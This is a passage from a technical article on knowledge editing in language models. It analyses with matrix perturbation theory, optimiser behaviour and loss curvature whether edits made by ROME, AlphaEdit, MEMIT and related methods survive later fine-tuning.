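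Even so, the choice of method can affect durability. It determines how the edit's output changes when the key changes, and larger edits tend to produce larger changes. The method can also alter U, which depends on error signals from the edited model. ROME and AlphaEdit keep Exᵢ small on ordinary text, so fine-tuning on such text should produce nearly the same U as without the edit. The minimum-norm edit adds 0.6 to the output for the common input (1, 0), which changes the error signals and therefore U.

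### When the key moves

Training usually changes earlier layers too, so the edited prompt produces a new key k + ε, where ε is the key drift. For an edit that was exact at k, the output becomes

(W + E + U)(k + ε) = v + Uk + Wε + Eε + Uε

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) splits the change in a layer's output in the same way, into the effect of the new weights on the old key and the effect of the key's drift through the new weights. Wu points out that a null-space constraint controls only the first effect. Anyone with copies of the model from before and after training can measure every term by running the edited prompt through both.

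Wε is the same for every editing method, since the original matrix responds to the drift however the editor computed E. The term that depends on the method is Eε. Here is what two drifts of equal length cost each edit in the two-input example, where the edit was meant to add 1 to the output:

| Edit | E | Loss when the rare input falls, ε = (0, −0.2) | Loss when the common input falls, ε = (−0.2, 0) |
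|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| ROME | (0.009, 1.243) | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| Ideal projection | (0, 1.25) | 0.25 | 0 |

Projection protects the edit against drift in common directions and exposes it to drift in rare ones. ROME's edit behaves almost identically.

Which edit is safest therefore depends on where keys drift. If every direction is equally likely, the typical loss is proportional to the norm of E, so the projection edit loses 25% more than the minimum-norm edit. If drift instead follows the pattern of ordinary inputs, with a covariance proportional to C, the typical loss is proportional to the square root of the disturbance tr(ECEᵀ). The minimum-norm edit then loses nearly five times as much as either of the others, and ROME's is the best of all exact edits, because it minimises that disturbance. (Both results are derived here.)

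Changing the prompt can shift a key a long way, even without further training. At a shifted key k′, a ROME edit delivers the fraction k′ᵀC⁻¹k / kᵀC⁻¹k of its residual. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured a normalised form of the numerator for 100 facts in Llama-2. It was 1.0 for the original key and generally below 0.4 when the subject was rephrased, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia". It ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 when the prompt included 512 tokens of unrelated text. If an edit already delivers only part of its residual on a rephrased prompt, a smaller disturbance from later training can make it fail there.

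Kaplan and colleagues measured drift caused by training by tracking the hidden state at the last token of a place's name in a middle layer. Its cosine distance from the original state (one minus the cosine similarity) rose to about 0.05 within the first pass through the data. It stayed there when the new names were random identifiers, but rose to about 0.11 when they resembled real names. If the vector's length stays constant, these distances correspond to movements of about 32% and 47% of its length, compared with 20% in the table. The MLP block computes the key from this hidden state, so the key's drift could be larger or smaller.

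Wu measured how drift builds up across layers by training a 48-layer model on word inflection in seven languages in turn, using two versions of LoRA, and then running unrelated mathematics and code through it. At the output of the first layer, the representations had moved by 7% to 13%. The movement peaked between layers 34 and 42, at 36% to 42% for code and 85% to 139% for mathematics. Edits in earlier layers therefore appear safer from key drift, although more layers follow them that training can change. These figures measure only the size of the drift, not how it divides between common and rare directions.

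In another version, Wu trained only a memory table that the model reads at its second layer, and left the weight matrices in every layer unchanged. By the end of the seven tasks, the final representations of prompts from the earlier tasks had still moved by 26% to 62% since the model learned them. The disturbance could pass through the later matrices only as key drift. General text moved much less in this version, and across all versions forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.85 with drift on the learned tasks' own prompts. Someone assessing an edit should therefore measure ε on the edited prompts, because stability on general text is weak evidence that those prompts are stable.

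### When the edit removes an output direction

An output projection edit responds differently, because it has no particular key. In the terms of *Steer2Edit* (2026), the input direction of E = −a ddᵀW is Wᵀd, the pattern of inputs that made the original matrix write along d. After later training, the output along d for an input x is

dᵀ(W + E + U)x = (1 − a) dᵀWx + dᵀUx

With a = 1 the original contribution is zero for every input, so key drift cannot bring it back. What can return is dᵀUx. Inserting the gradient sum gives (derived here)

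dᵀU = −η Σ (d · δᵢ)xᵢᵀ

Later training restores the removed direction d only to the extent that the error signals δᵢ have a component along it. If writing along d would lower the fine-tuning loss, d · δᵢ is negative and training restores some of that output. Plain gradient descent leaves the edit in place if writing along d does not affect the loss, even when it changes the rest of the matrix a lot.

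Fine-tuning first restores the matrix's output along d for inputs that occur in the fine-tuning text. For example, ten steps with learning rate 0.1, input (1, 0) and an error signal of −0.2 along d give dᵀU = (0.2, 0). The matrix then writes 0.2 along d again for the input (1, 0) but still writes nothing along d for (0, 1). A test on prompts unlike the fine-tuning text could therefore miss the change. The formula covers only one matrix. Other matrices may also learn to write along d, so the behaviour can return while dᵀU is still zero.

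### What the simple rule leaves out

Most fine-tuning does not use plain gradient descent. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) notes that, unless gradients are tiny, this effectively reduces to moving each weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. For a single training token, the change in the output at the key is then

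−η sign(δ)(sign(x) · k)

where sign replaces every entry with 1, −1 or 0 (derived here). Perpendicular inputs are no longer safe. The input (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the key (0.6, 0.8), but its signs are (1, −1), whose dot product with the key is −0.2.

Adam also enlarges updates to weights that ordinary text barely uses. With the input (1, 0.01), the gradient for the second weight is a hundredth of the gradient for the first, but a sign step moves both equally. The rare input then accounts for 57% of the disturbance at the key, compared with 1.3% under plain gradient descent. This is a possible mechanism for Cheng and colleagues' suggestion, since Adam can substantially change the weights along rarely used directions. The example overstates the effect, because real gradients fluctuate from step to step and the rare directions of C seldom line up with single weights.

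Adam's step can have a component along a direction even if the averaged gradient has none. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds the size of that component. The bound is proportional to how unevenly Adam scales the different weights, and it is zero if the scaling is uniform.

The same division in Adam weakens attempts to protect a direction by shrinking the gradient along it. If a training method reduces that component to a fraction 1 − α of its original size, Adam's divisor shrinks too, and the effective learning rate along that direction rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − α). In the idealised case the two factors cancel, so the method gives no protection. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, found the predicted rise accurate to within 8% at eight values of α in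 a model with 256 million weights. They present the analysis as a diagnostic because it follows a single direction, while Adam scales each weight's update separately.

Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps the gradient's singular directions but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*). The rows of the update are still combinations of training inputs, so, as under plain gradient descent, the update doesn't change the layer's output for a key perpendicular to all of them. This result is derived here and assumes an exact calculation without weight decay. However, Muon also moves the weights as far along the gradient's weak directions as along its dominant ones, which makes an edit that relies on rare inputs more vulnerable.

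Weight decay shrinks the matrix regardless of the training data. *GradPower* (2025) gives a form of Adam in which decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the total factor is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, so W and E both shrink by about 1%. That is too little to explain the loss of an edit, since halving E this way would take nearly 700,000 steps. In LoRA training the decay acts on A and B, so the frozen matrix W + E doesn't shrink.

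The rule also covers only the edited matrix, but later layers determine how the model uses that matrix's output. Wen and Zhang isolated the effect of later layers by making ROME edits in the first layer of GPT2-XL and then training only the layers beyond a threshold. The edited matrix and its key could not change, so U and ε were both zero. Retention was lower when training started at layer 10 than when it started at a later layer. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as facts from the original training.

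In a second test, they edited layer 10 and trained only five neighbouring layers at a time. Retention was lowest when those five were centred on layer 10. This suggests that the direct disturbance Uk matters most, but the comparison isn't clean, because the five layers also included layers before the edit, which change the key, and layers after it.

### How much disturbance an answer can absorb

A disturbed output doesn't necessarily change the answer. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and at each step the most probable token is the one with the highest logit. Let m be the edited answer's lead, its logit minus that of a competitor, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the edited matrix's output at the key. To first order, the lead after training is

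m + g · (Uk + Wε + Eε + Uε) + h

where h collects the effects of everything training changed outside this matrix and its key. The competitor overtakes the edited answer only if this total falls below zero. A large disturbance perpendicular to g does no harm, while a small one along −g can be enough.

In the two-input example, suppose the edited answer leads by 2.5, each unit of output adds 5 to the lead, and Wε and h are zero. Training adds U = (−0.5, 0) and the key drifts by (0, −0.2), so Uε is also zero. The minimum-norm edit loses 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46 units of output, and its answer still leads by 0.2. ROME's edit and the projection edit each lose about 0.55, and their answers fall behind by about 0.25. If the key drifts by (−0.2, 0) instead, all three answers stay ahead, and the projection edit has the largest lead, 1.5.

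Wu shows that if training leaves the output matrix unchanged, the edited token's logit lead over a competitor changes by exactly the dot product of the difference between the two tokens' rows in that matrix and the change in the final hidden state. Dividing the lead by the length of the row difference gives the smallest change in the hidden state that could produce a tie. The token that could overtake with the smallest change is not always the one with the second-highest logit, because a lower-scoring token with a very different row may need less change.

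Yan and colleagues derive a related condition for the edit itself under a simplified model. The new value must first overcome the old answer's lead and then build its own. Only this new lead protects the edit during later training, and even a substantial one may not be enough. In Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example, Apple's initial probability corresponds to a lead of at least 4.8 logits over any competitor, yet Intel overtook it.

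The apparent size of the lead also depends on the test. On CounterFact, efficacy requires the new answer to lead only the original one. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, Cheng and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the model generates the new answer, so that answer must lead every competitor. LoRA fine-tuning of GPT-J after 10,000 MEMIT edits lowered success by 4.8 points on CounterFact and 30.1 on zsRE. The datasets contain different facts, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

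Whether an edit survives should depend on the size of its lead relative to the disturbance from later training. In Kaplan and colleagues' approximate model, the probability of forgetting a fact depends on its lead before fine-tuning, divided by the product of the learning rate and the square root of the summed squared overlaps with the new facts' keys. Cheng and colleagues' measurements support this only indirectly. In a sample of 20 edits that survived fine-tuning and 20 that did not, the erased edits had changed the edited model's internal activations less when they were first made. A smaller change may have given those answers a smaller lead, but the comparison didn't measure the leads.

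## Bounding the disturbance with singular gaps and subspace angles

Multiplying the later update U by the key k gives the disturbance Uk. Before training, only rougher facts about U are available, such as its likely size and which input directions it will use. Matrix perturbation theory turns these facts into guarantees, the simplest of which limits the disturbance at the key itself. The classical theorems of Weyl, Davis and Kahan, and Wedin limit how far a matrix's main directions can turn, which is a different question from whether an edit still works.

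### A direct bound at the key

The row space of U is the set of all vectors that combinations of its rows can produce. Split the key k into a part inside the row space and a part perpendicular to it. U sends the perpendicular part to zero, because that part has a zero dot product with every row. If φ is the angle between k and the row space, the part inside has length ‖k‖ cos φ. U can stretch it by at most its largest singular value, written ‖U‖₂, so

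‖Uk‖ ≤ ‖U‖₂ ‖k‖ cos φ

With ‖U‖₂ = 0.5, ‖k‖ = 1 and φ = 80°, the disturbance cannot exceed 0.087. Without the angle, the limit would be 0.5.

The angle helps only if U ignores some input directions. A LoRA update of rank q has a row space of at most q dimensions, but full fine-tuning can produce rows that span every direction, and then φ is zero. Most of U may still act on a few directions. To find them, use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

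U = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here the sᵢ are the singular values, from largest to smallest. The input directions vᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the output directions uᵢ. If φⱼ is the angle between the key and the space spanned by the first j input directions, then (derived here)

‖Uk‖² ≤ ‖k‖² (s₁² cos² φⱼ + sⱼ₊₁² sin² φⱼ)

Suppose s₁ is 0.5, every singular value after the first j is at most 0.02, and φⱼ is 80°. The limit is then 0.089, almost as low as before, even though U now acts on every direction.

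### Computing the angles between subspaces

An editor who has changed many facts may want one bound that covers all their keys. The keys span a subspace, and principal angles measure how far it is from coinciding with another one. Comparing the vectors that define the two subspaces one by one would not work, because the same subspace has many possible sets of defining vectors. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a definition that avoids the problem and also serves as a recipe:

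1. For each subspace, find perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it, and make them the columns of the matrices Q₁ and Q₂.
2. Compute Q₁ᵀQ₂, which contains the dot product of every column of Q₁ with every column of Q₂.
3. Find the singular values of this product, which all lie between 0 and 1.
4. Take the arccosine of each singular value. The results are the principal angles.

For example, suppose one plane contains the directions east and north, and another contains east and a direction 30° above north. The product Q₁ᵀQ₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.866), so its singular values are 1 and 0.866 and the principal angles are 0° and 30°. The 0° angle corresponds to the east–west line that the planes share, and the 30° angle is the tilt between them.

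When there are many edits, the smallest principal angle θ₁ between the span of their keys and the row space of U gives a worst-case bound of ‖Uk‖ ≤ ‖U‖₂‖k‖ cos θ₁ for every key k in the span (derived here). Computing φ separately for each key usually gives a better bound, because θ₁ is zero if the span and the row space share even one direction, even when each actual key is nearly perpendicular to the row space.

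The largest principal angle indicates whether a subspace has moved, because the angle between two subspaces of equal dimension is zero only if they coincide.

### How far singular directions can turn

Weyl's inequality concerns the singular values. Adding U to a matrix M moves none of them by more than ‖U‖₂:

|σᵢ(M + U) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖U‖₂

If an edited matrix has singular values 5 and 3 and ‖U‖₂ is 0.5, training leaves the first between 4.5 and 5.5 and the second between 2.5 and 3.5.

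The directions that belong to these values have no such unconditional guarantee. The reason is easiest to see for a symmetric matrix S, which has eigenvectors. Let u be an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, and let û be an eigenvector of the changed matrix S + D with eigenvalue λ̂. Then ûᵀDu = ûᵀ(S + D)u − ûᵀSu = (λ̂ − λ)ûᵀu, which gives

ûᵀu = ûᵀDu / (λ̂ − λ)

The overlap between the old direction u and a different new direction û is proportional to the change D divided by the distance between their eigenvalues. If that distance is small, a small change can turn the direction a long way.

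The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this from pairs of eigenvectors to whole subspaces. Let θ be the largest principal angle between a subspace spanned by eigenvectors of S and the corresponding subspace of S + D. Then

sin θ ≤ ‖D‖₂ / Δ

where Δ is the gap that separates the old eigenvalues inside the subspace from the new eigenvalues outside it. The new eigenvalues are unknown before training. *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022) proves a version for the top j eigenvectors that needs only the old ones:

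sin θ ≤ 2‖D‖₂ / (λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

The proof uses Weyl's inequality. If ‖D‖₂ is less than half the old gap, at least half of that gap remains, which gives the factor of 2. If ‖D‖₂ is larger, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound holds trivially and is not useful.

Weight matrices are usually rectangular. Wedin's theorem is the analogue for such matrices, as *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) puts it, and it covers input and output directions together. Its original conditions mix old and new singular values, as *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) points out, but Weyl's inequality can again remove the new ones. For the leading output direction u and input direction v of the edited matrix, the form in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* becomes

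sin θ ≤ max(‖Uv‖, ‖Uᵀu‖) / (σ₁ − σ₂ − ‖U‖₂)

provided that ‖U‖₂ is smaller than the singular gap σ₁ − σ₂. The numerator is never more than ‖U‖₂.

Suppose an edit gives the matrix its largest singular value, 5, and the next largest is 3. If later training adds an update U with ‖U‖₂ = 0.5, the sine of the angle between the old and new top singular directions is at most 0.5/(5 − 3 − 0.5) = 0.5/1.5, so the direction turns by at most 19.5°. If the next largest singular value is 4.6 instead, the gap of 0.4 is smaller than ‖U‖₂ and the theorem gives no bound.

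Knowing more about U can tighten the first result. If U barely acts on the edit's directions, with ‖Uv‖ and ‖Uᵀu‖ at most 0.05, the limit falls from 19.5° to 1.9°.

Someone who also has the original matrix W can subtract it from the trained one and study E + U. A rank-one edit has only one nonzero singular value, so the gap equals the norm of E. For an edit of norm 5 and the same U, the leading direction of E + U lies within arcsin(0.5/4.5), or 6.4°, of the edit's direction (derived here). This helps find an inherited edit, but it doesn't show that the edit still works.

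### Why rotation and survival can differ

A singular direction can turn a long way while the output at the key hardly changes. The following example rescales a two-by-two case from *Spectral Methods for Data Science*. The edited matrix has rows (5, 0) and (0, 4.6), and the key is (1, 0). Later training adds a matrix U with rows (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), whose largest singular value is 0.28. The trained matrix has rows (4.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 4.8), and its leading direction has turned 45°, from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

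The output at the key has moved only from (5, 0) to (4.8, 0.2), a change of less than 6% of its length. When two singular values are nearly equal, the matrix stretches every input between their directions by almost the same factor, so the order of the two directions has little effect on any output.

Later training can also erase an edit without rotating the leading singular direction. Let W have rows (3.5, 0) and (0, 3), and let the edit add 1.5 to the first entry, which produces singular values of 5 and 3. If later training subtracts the same 1.5, the edit is completely gone but the leading direction is still (1, 0), so a test for rotation would miss the loss. Stable directions also don't protect an edit against key drift or changes in how later layers use the output.

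The direct bound on Uk is therefore better for predicting whether an edit survives. The gap theorems are more useful when the editor relies on the subspace itself, as in a null-space projection edit.

### When the null space moves

AlphaEdit estimates its null space from the key covariance C before any later training. When training changes earlier layers, ordinary text produces different inputs to the edited matrix, and C becomes C + D. Both matrices are symmetric, so the Davis–Kahan theorem applies. In the last formula, λⱼ is now the smallest eigenvalue classed as common, and λⱼ₊₁ is the largest classed as rare. The same bound holds for the null space, because it is perpendicular to the common subspace and turns by the same largest angle.

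In the two-input example, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. A change with ‖D‖₂ = 5 can turn the null space by at most arcsin(10/99), or 5.8°. A real covariance has thousands of eigenvalues, and AlphaEdit puts its cut-off at 0.01 whether or not there is a gap there. If the eigenvalues on either side were 0.012 and 0.008, a change with ‖D‖₂ = 0.002 would be enough to make the bound useless.

The editor mainly cares how much the edit disturbs ordinary text after later training, and we can bound that disturbance without assuming a gap. If every direction in the old null space had an eigenvalue of at most τ, the disturbance is at most (τ + ‖D‖₂)‖E‖² (derived here).

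Two changes of the same size show how little the angle reveals. The ideal projection edit (0, 1.25) starts with a disturbance of 1.563:

- If D has rows (0, 5) and (5, 0), the null space turns by 2.9°, but the disturbance stays at 1.563.
- If D has rows (0, 0) and (0, 5), the null space doesn't turn at all, but the disturbance rises sixfold to 9.375, exactly the limit that the bound allows.

The second change can also expose the edit to larger updates, because the fine-tuning text may now use the formerly rare direction more.

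### What successive edits do to output directions

The published measurements of these subspaces follow models through further edits and look mainly at side effects. They do not test later fine-tuning.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured the outputs of down-projection matrices on 100,000 prompts. They computed the principal components, which are the directions along which the outputs vary most, and compared the leading ones before and after a series of edits. A cosine of 1 in these results from layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct means that the subspace has not moved:

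| Edits | Top 10 directions | Top 100 | Top 200 | Top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 1 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 0.003 |
| AlphaEdit, 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.552 | 0.128 | 0.002 |
| ROME, 1 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.926 | 0.002 |
| ROME, 10 | 0.971 | 0.893 | 0.412 | 0.001 |
| ROME, 20 | 0.274 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The paper describes these figures as cosines of the smallest principal angle, but they must be cosines of the largest. The smallest angle cannot grow when both subspaces gain directions, and these cosines mostly fall from left to right, which means the angle is growing.

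The ten leading directions stayed within about 13° of their original subspace through 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, but ROME destroyed this alignment after its tenth edit and before its twentieth. Wider subspaces were less stable with both methods.

The results for single edits are harder to trust. After one AlphaEdit edit, the top 2,000 directions appear to have moved almost as far as possible, yet after the second edit they are nearly back in place. Accumulating damage would not disappear after another edit. The row for ROME's first edit is also almost the same as AlphaEdit's. A different sample of text could produce this pattern without any edit, since small eigenvalues lie close together and their directions turn easily.

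Ren and colleagues also measured relative amplification, which is the change along a direction divided by the typical size of the original signal there:

Rᵢ = √n |cᵢ| / σᵢ

where cᵢ is the change along direction i, σᵢ is that direction's singular value in the matrix of all the outputs, and n is the number of prompts. The same absolute change gives a larger ratio where the signal is weak. That much follows from the definition, and the paper says explicitly that a weak direction need not be an important one.

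In layers 5 to 30 of the same model, a single edit by AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME reportedly pushed the ratio above 1 in over 99.9% of directions. Yet the same paper found that AlphaEdit barely affected reasoning scores even after 100 edits, whereas an edit that changed almost every direction by more than its normal size should ruin the model at once. The average size of the change was also the same for all three methods to two decimal places in layers 10 to 30. Comparing outputs from mismatched prompts would produce changes this large and this similar, so these ratios are weak evidence about what one edit does.

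Over longer series of edits, edits were less successful when the ratio was larger. The rank correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Amplification and damage both grow with the number of edits, so the correlations don't show that one causes the other.

### What successive edits do to the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the singular directions of the weight matrices themselves in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. When they kept only the leading directions whose singular values make up 5% of the total, Llama-3-8B retained about 62.6% of its original performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

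They then divided the directions into ten groups, each accounting for a tenth of the sum, and added random changes of equal norm to one group at a time. Changes to the leading groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest three had little effect. Part of the difference may come from the design, because the leading groups contain fewer directions and a change of the same norm is more concentrated in them.

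This result is compatible with Ren and colleagues' emphasis on weak directions, because a change can be large relative to a weak signal and still have little effect on what the model does.

Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Edit success and GLUE performance fell quickly after round 10 and had almost collapsed by round 20. The similarity between the old and new dominant parts of the matrix dropped sharply only after about round 15, too late to serve as a warning. By the end, the leading directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. This change took far longer with AlphaEdit, but after 10,000 edits the best match between a leading direction and any original one had a cosine below 0.3.

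Such rotation is unsurprising given the size of the changes. In GPT-J, 2,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one matrix from 106 to 5,590, so the accumulated change was at least 50 times as large as the original matrix. Wedin's theorem gives no bound for a change of that size, and the new leading directions come mostly from the edits.

The same paper introduces REVIVE, a filter for edits. Before an edit is added, REVIVE expresses it in the singular directions of the current matrix and deletes every component that reads from or writes to a leading direction. The protected directions make up 10% of the sum of singular values by default. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the results with and without the filter were:

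| Method | Efficacy on CounterFact | Efficacy on zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 0.08% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 83.5% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | not compared here | 93.4% |

AlphaEdit alone already scored 90.6% on zsRE, so it gained much less from the filter there. Zhang and colleagues report that the protected directions kept a similarity of 1 throughout. The filter guarantees that they remain singular directions (derived here), so this result mostly shows that the software works correctly and adds little evidence for the theory.

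REVIVE also kept the matrix's norm much smaller, at 163 after 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, compared with 20,947 without the filter. The improvement could therefore come from limiting the size of the edits as well as from protecting particular directions. When REVIVE protected more directions in Llama-3-8B, raising the protected share from 5% to 30%, the score for preserving related facts rose from 59.7% to 71.9%, but efficacy fell from 94.5% to 88.9%.

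None of these experiments shows whether REVIVE makes an edit more durable under fine-tuning. Filtering E doesn't change Uk for a given U and key k.

### No published bound on retention

No published theorem appears to bound the probability that an edited answer survives a fine-tuning run. The existing bounds cover other quantities. Liu and colleagues limit how fast a matrix grows under further edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) bounds how far a key would have to move for the matrix to keep producing the same value after further edits. That bound rises with the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. But a model doesn't move its keys to compensate for a changed matrix, so the bound doesn't determine what the model will answer.

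PRUNE, the method built on that analysis, limits the singular values of the accumulated edits. Liu and colleagues prove that adding such a limit after an editor computes its change leaves the editor's growth bound in place. When they added PRUNE and three similar methods to a version of AlphaEdit without a history term, the benefit lasted for only a few hundred edits.

Work on fine-tuning is empirical. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed a model's internal activations much more than editing did, in every layer. Many edits survive despite these larger changes, so a useful bound has to account for the direction of the changes as well as their size.

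The pieces above do give a sufficient condition for survival (derived here, to first order). With the lead m, its gradient g, the key drift ε and the outside effects h defined as before, the edited answer stays ahead if

m − |h| > ‖g‖ (‖U‖₂‖k‖ cos φ + ‖W + E + U‖₂‖ε‖)

Suppose the lead is 2.5, the gradient has length 5, and the disturbance limit is the 0.087 from the first example. If the key doesn't drift and h is zero, training can reduce the lead by at most 0.43, so the answer is safe. If the key instead drifts by a tenth of its length, in a matrix whose largest singular value may be as high as 5.5, the possible reduction rises to 3.2. This is more than the lead, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to survive.

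The actual loss may be far smaller, because the drift may lie in directions that the matrix hardly responds to. The term h is harder to bound in advance, because it depends on how training changes every other matrix that affects the answer.

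## Reading the loss landscape: which edits training pulls back

Training responds to the edited model's errors, so the later update U depends on the edit, although the bounds so far treat it as independent. If an edit makes the model worse at the fine-tuning text, gradient steps remove some of the edit. The speed of removal depends on the curvature of the training loss, which is how fast the loss rises as the weights move along the edit's direction.

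### How fast an edit decays

Let e be the strength of an edit, with 1 for the full edit and 0 for the unedited weights. Suppose the later training loss is lowest at e = 0 and rises as ½λe², where λ is its curvature along the edit. The gradient is then λe, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

e ← e − ηλe = (1 − ηλ)e

After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the edit remains. With a learning rate η of 0.1, an edit along a direction with curvature λ = 1 shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size after 100 steps, and it loses half its size in the first 7. With a curvature of 0.01, about 90% remains after 100 steps, and losing half takes 693. If ηλ exceeds 2, each step lands farther from the minimum than it started, and training diverges.

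Most edits have parts along many directions, and each part decays at its own rate. For an edit with half of its squared norm in a direction of curvature 1 and half in a direction of curvature 0.01, the formula of Glass and colleagues implies that training reverses 55% of the edit in 100 steps and 82% in 1,000 (derived here). Weight persistence falls quickly and then levels off, so the first few steps of training are a poor predictor of later decay.

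### When the model fails

The formula assumes plain gradient descent on a loss that stays quadratic over the whole distance. It also places the minimum at the unedited weights. If the minimum lies at some other strength e*, the strength after t steps is

e* + (1 − ηλ)ᵗ(1 − e*)

Fine-tuning text that teaches the same fact as the edit has e* = 1, so training on it does not remove the edit, however high the curvature is. In a very flat direction the minimum can be far away, and training then moves the weights towards it at an almost constant rate.

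The formula also leaves out other weights that could cancel the edit. Suppose the loss is ½(e + f)², where f is the change in some other weight and starts at 0. The gradients for e and f are equal, so training ends with e = ½ and f = −½. Half of the edit is still in the matrix, but f cancels its effect on the loss (derived here).

Training usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. Suppose this noise has mean zero and standard deviation 1 at every step. After the same 100 steps, the strength of the edit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 if λ = 1 and 0.95 if λ = 0.01 (derived here). Training keeps correcting earlier random steps where curvature is high, but they accumulate in a flat direction. The flat edit keeps 90% of its strength on average, but in a single run the noise could erase or double it.

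That comparison assumes equally strong noise in both directions, which probably overstates the noise in flat ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, trained small networks on data with ten classes and examined the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. They used principal angles to compare the Hessian's ten sharpest directions with the ten along which the gradients of individual examples were largest. The two subspaces overlapped almost completely through most of training. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, the standard deviation for the flat edit falls from 0.95 to 0.095.

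### What the pull does to each kind of edit

Suppose the later loss is half the average squared change that the edit makes to the matrix's output, or ½tr(ECEᵀ), with C computed on the fine-tuning text. Each gradient step then multiplies E on the right by I − ηC (derived here), so the parts of the edit that respond to common inputs decay fastest. In the two-input example, with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, 100 steps have these effects:

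| Edit | E before | E after | Output added at the key, originally 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.00, 0.72) | 0.58 |
| ROME | (0.009, 1.243) | (0.00, 1.12) | 0.90 |
| Ideal projection | (0, 1.25) | (0, 1.13) | 0.90 |

The three edits now lose different amounts at the key, whereas under a fixed U they would lose equal amounts. The minimum-norm edit loses the most because it disturbs ordinary text more than the others do, which produces larger error signals.

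The decay model doesn't explain why AlphaEdit's edits had greater losses than MEMIT's in Cheng and colleagues' tests, because MEMIT's formula also turns edits away from common inputs.

### Two losses, two curvatures

The curvature λ belongs to the later training loss and determines how hard training pulls on the edit. The edit also has a loss of its own, such as the negative log-probability of the new answer. The curvature of that loss, κ, determines how much a given displacement hurts. If the edit's own loss is lowest at full strength, it rises by

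½κ(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)²

With κ = 10, the same learning rate and 100 steps, the edit's own loss rises by 5 if λ = 1 but by only 0.045 if λ = 0.01. With κ = 0.1, even complete removal would raise it by only 0.05. But if removing an edit raises its loss so little, the edit can't have lowered that loss much, so a successful edit cannot have a very small κ along its whole length.

The edit's loss and the training loss are sharp in different directions. If only the edited matrix changes, and only its output at the key affects the answer, the edit's loss has no curvature along changes that are perpendicular to the key on the input side. The training loss is sharp along inputs that occur often in the fine-tuning text. The proof of a lemma in *CoUn* (2025), a paper on removing training data from image classifiers, relies on the similar point that a solution that is flat for the retained data need not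 be flat for the data to be forgotten.

### Editing along low-curvature directions

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, build an editing method on the first kind of curvature, using general text in place of the later training data. They minimise the edit's loss under the constraint that a capability loss, measured on a reference sample such as Wikipedia text, hardly changes. If the original weights θ₀ minimise the capability loss, a second-order approximation turns the constraint into

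(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

where θ contains the edited weights, H is the Hessian of the capability loss and ε is a small tolerance.

Language models rarely sit at such a minimum, so the loss also has a slope. Ikram and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the loss change that is linear in the model's outputs. The remainder, a Bregman divergence, has no slope at θ₀. Its second-order part replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix

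Γ = average of JᵀH_yJ

Here J lists how much each output changes with each weight, and H_y is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

Γ is too large to store. One down-projection matrix in GPT2-XL has 6,400 × 1,600 weights, so its Γ would have about 10¹⁴ entries. Ikram and colleagues use K-FAC, an approximation that treats each matrix separately and writes its Γ as the Kronecker product C ⊗ S. C is the key covariance, and S is the corresponding average for gradients with respect to the matrix's outputs. The two factors have only 43.5 million entries between them. With this approximation, the curvature along an edit is (derived here)

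tr(SECEᵀ) / ‖E‖²

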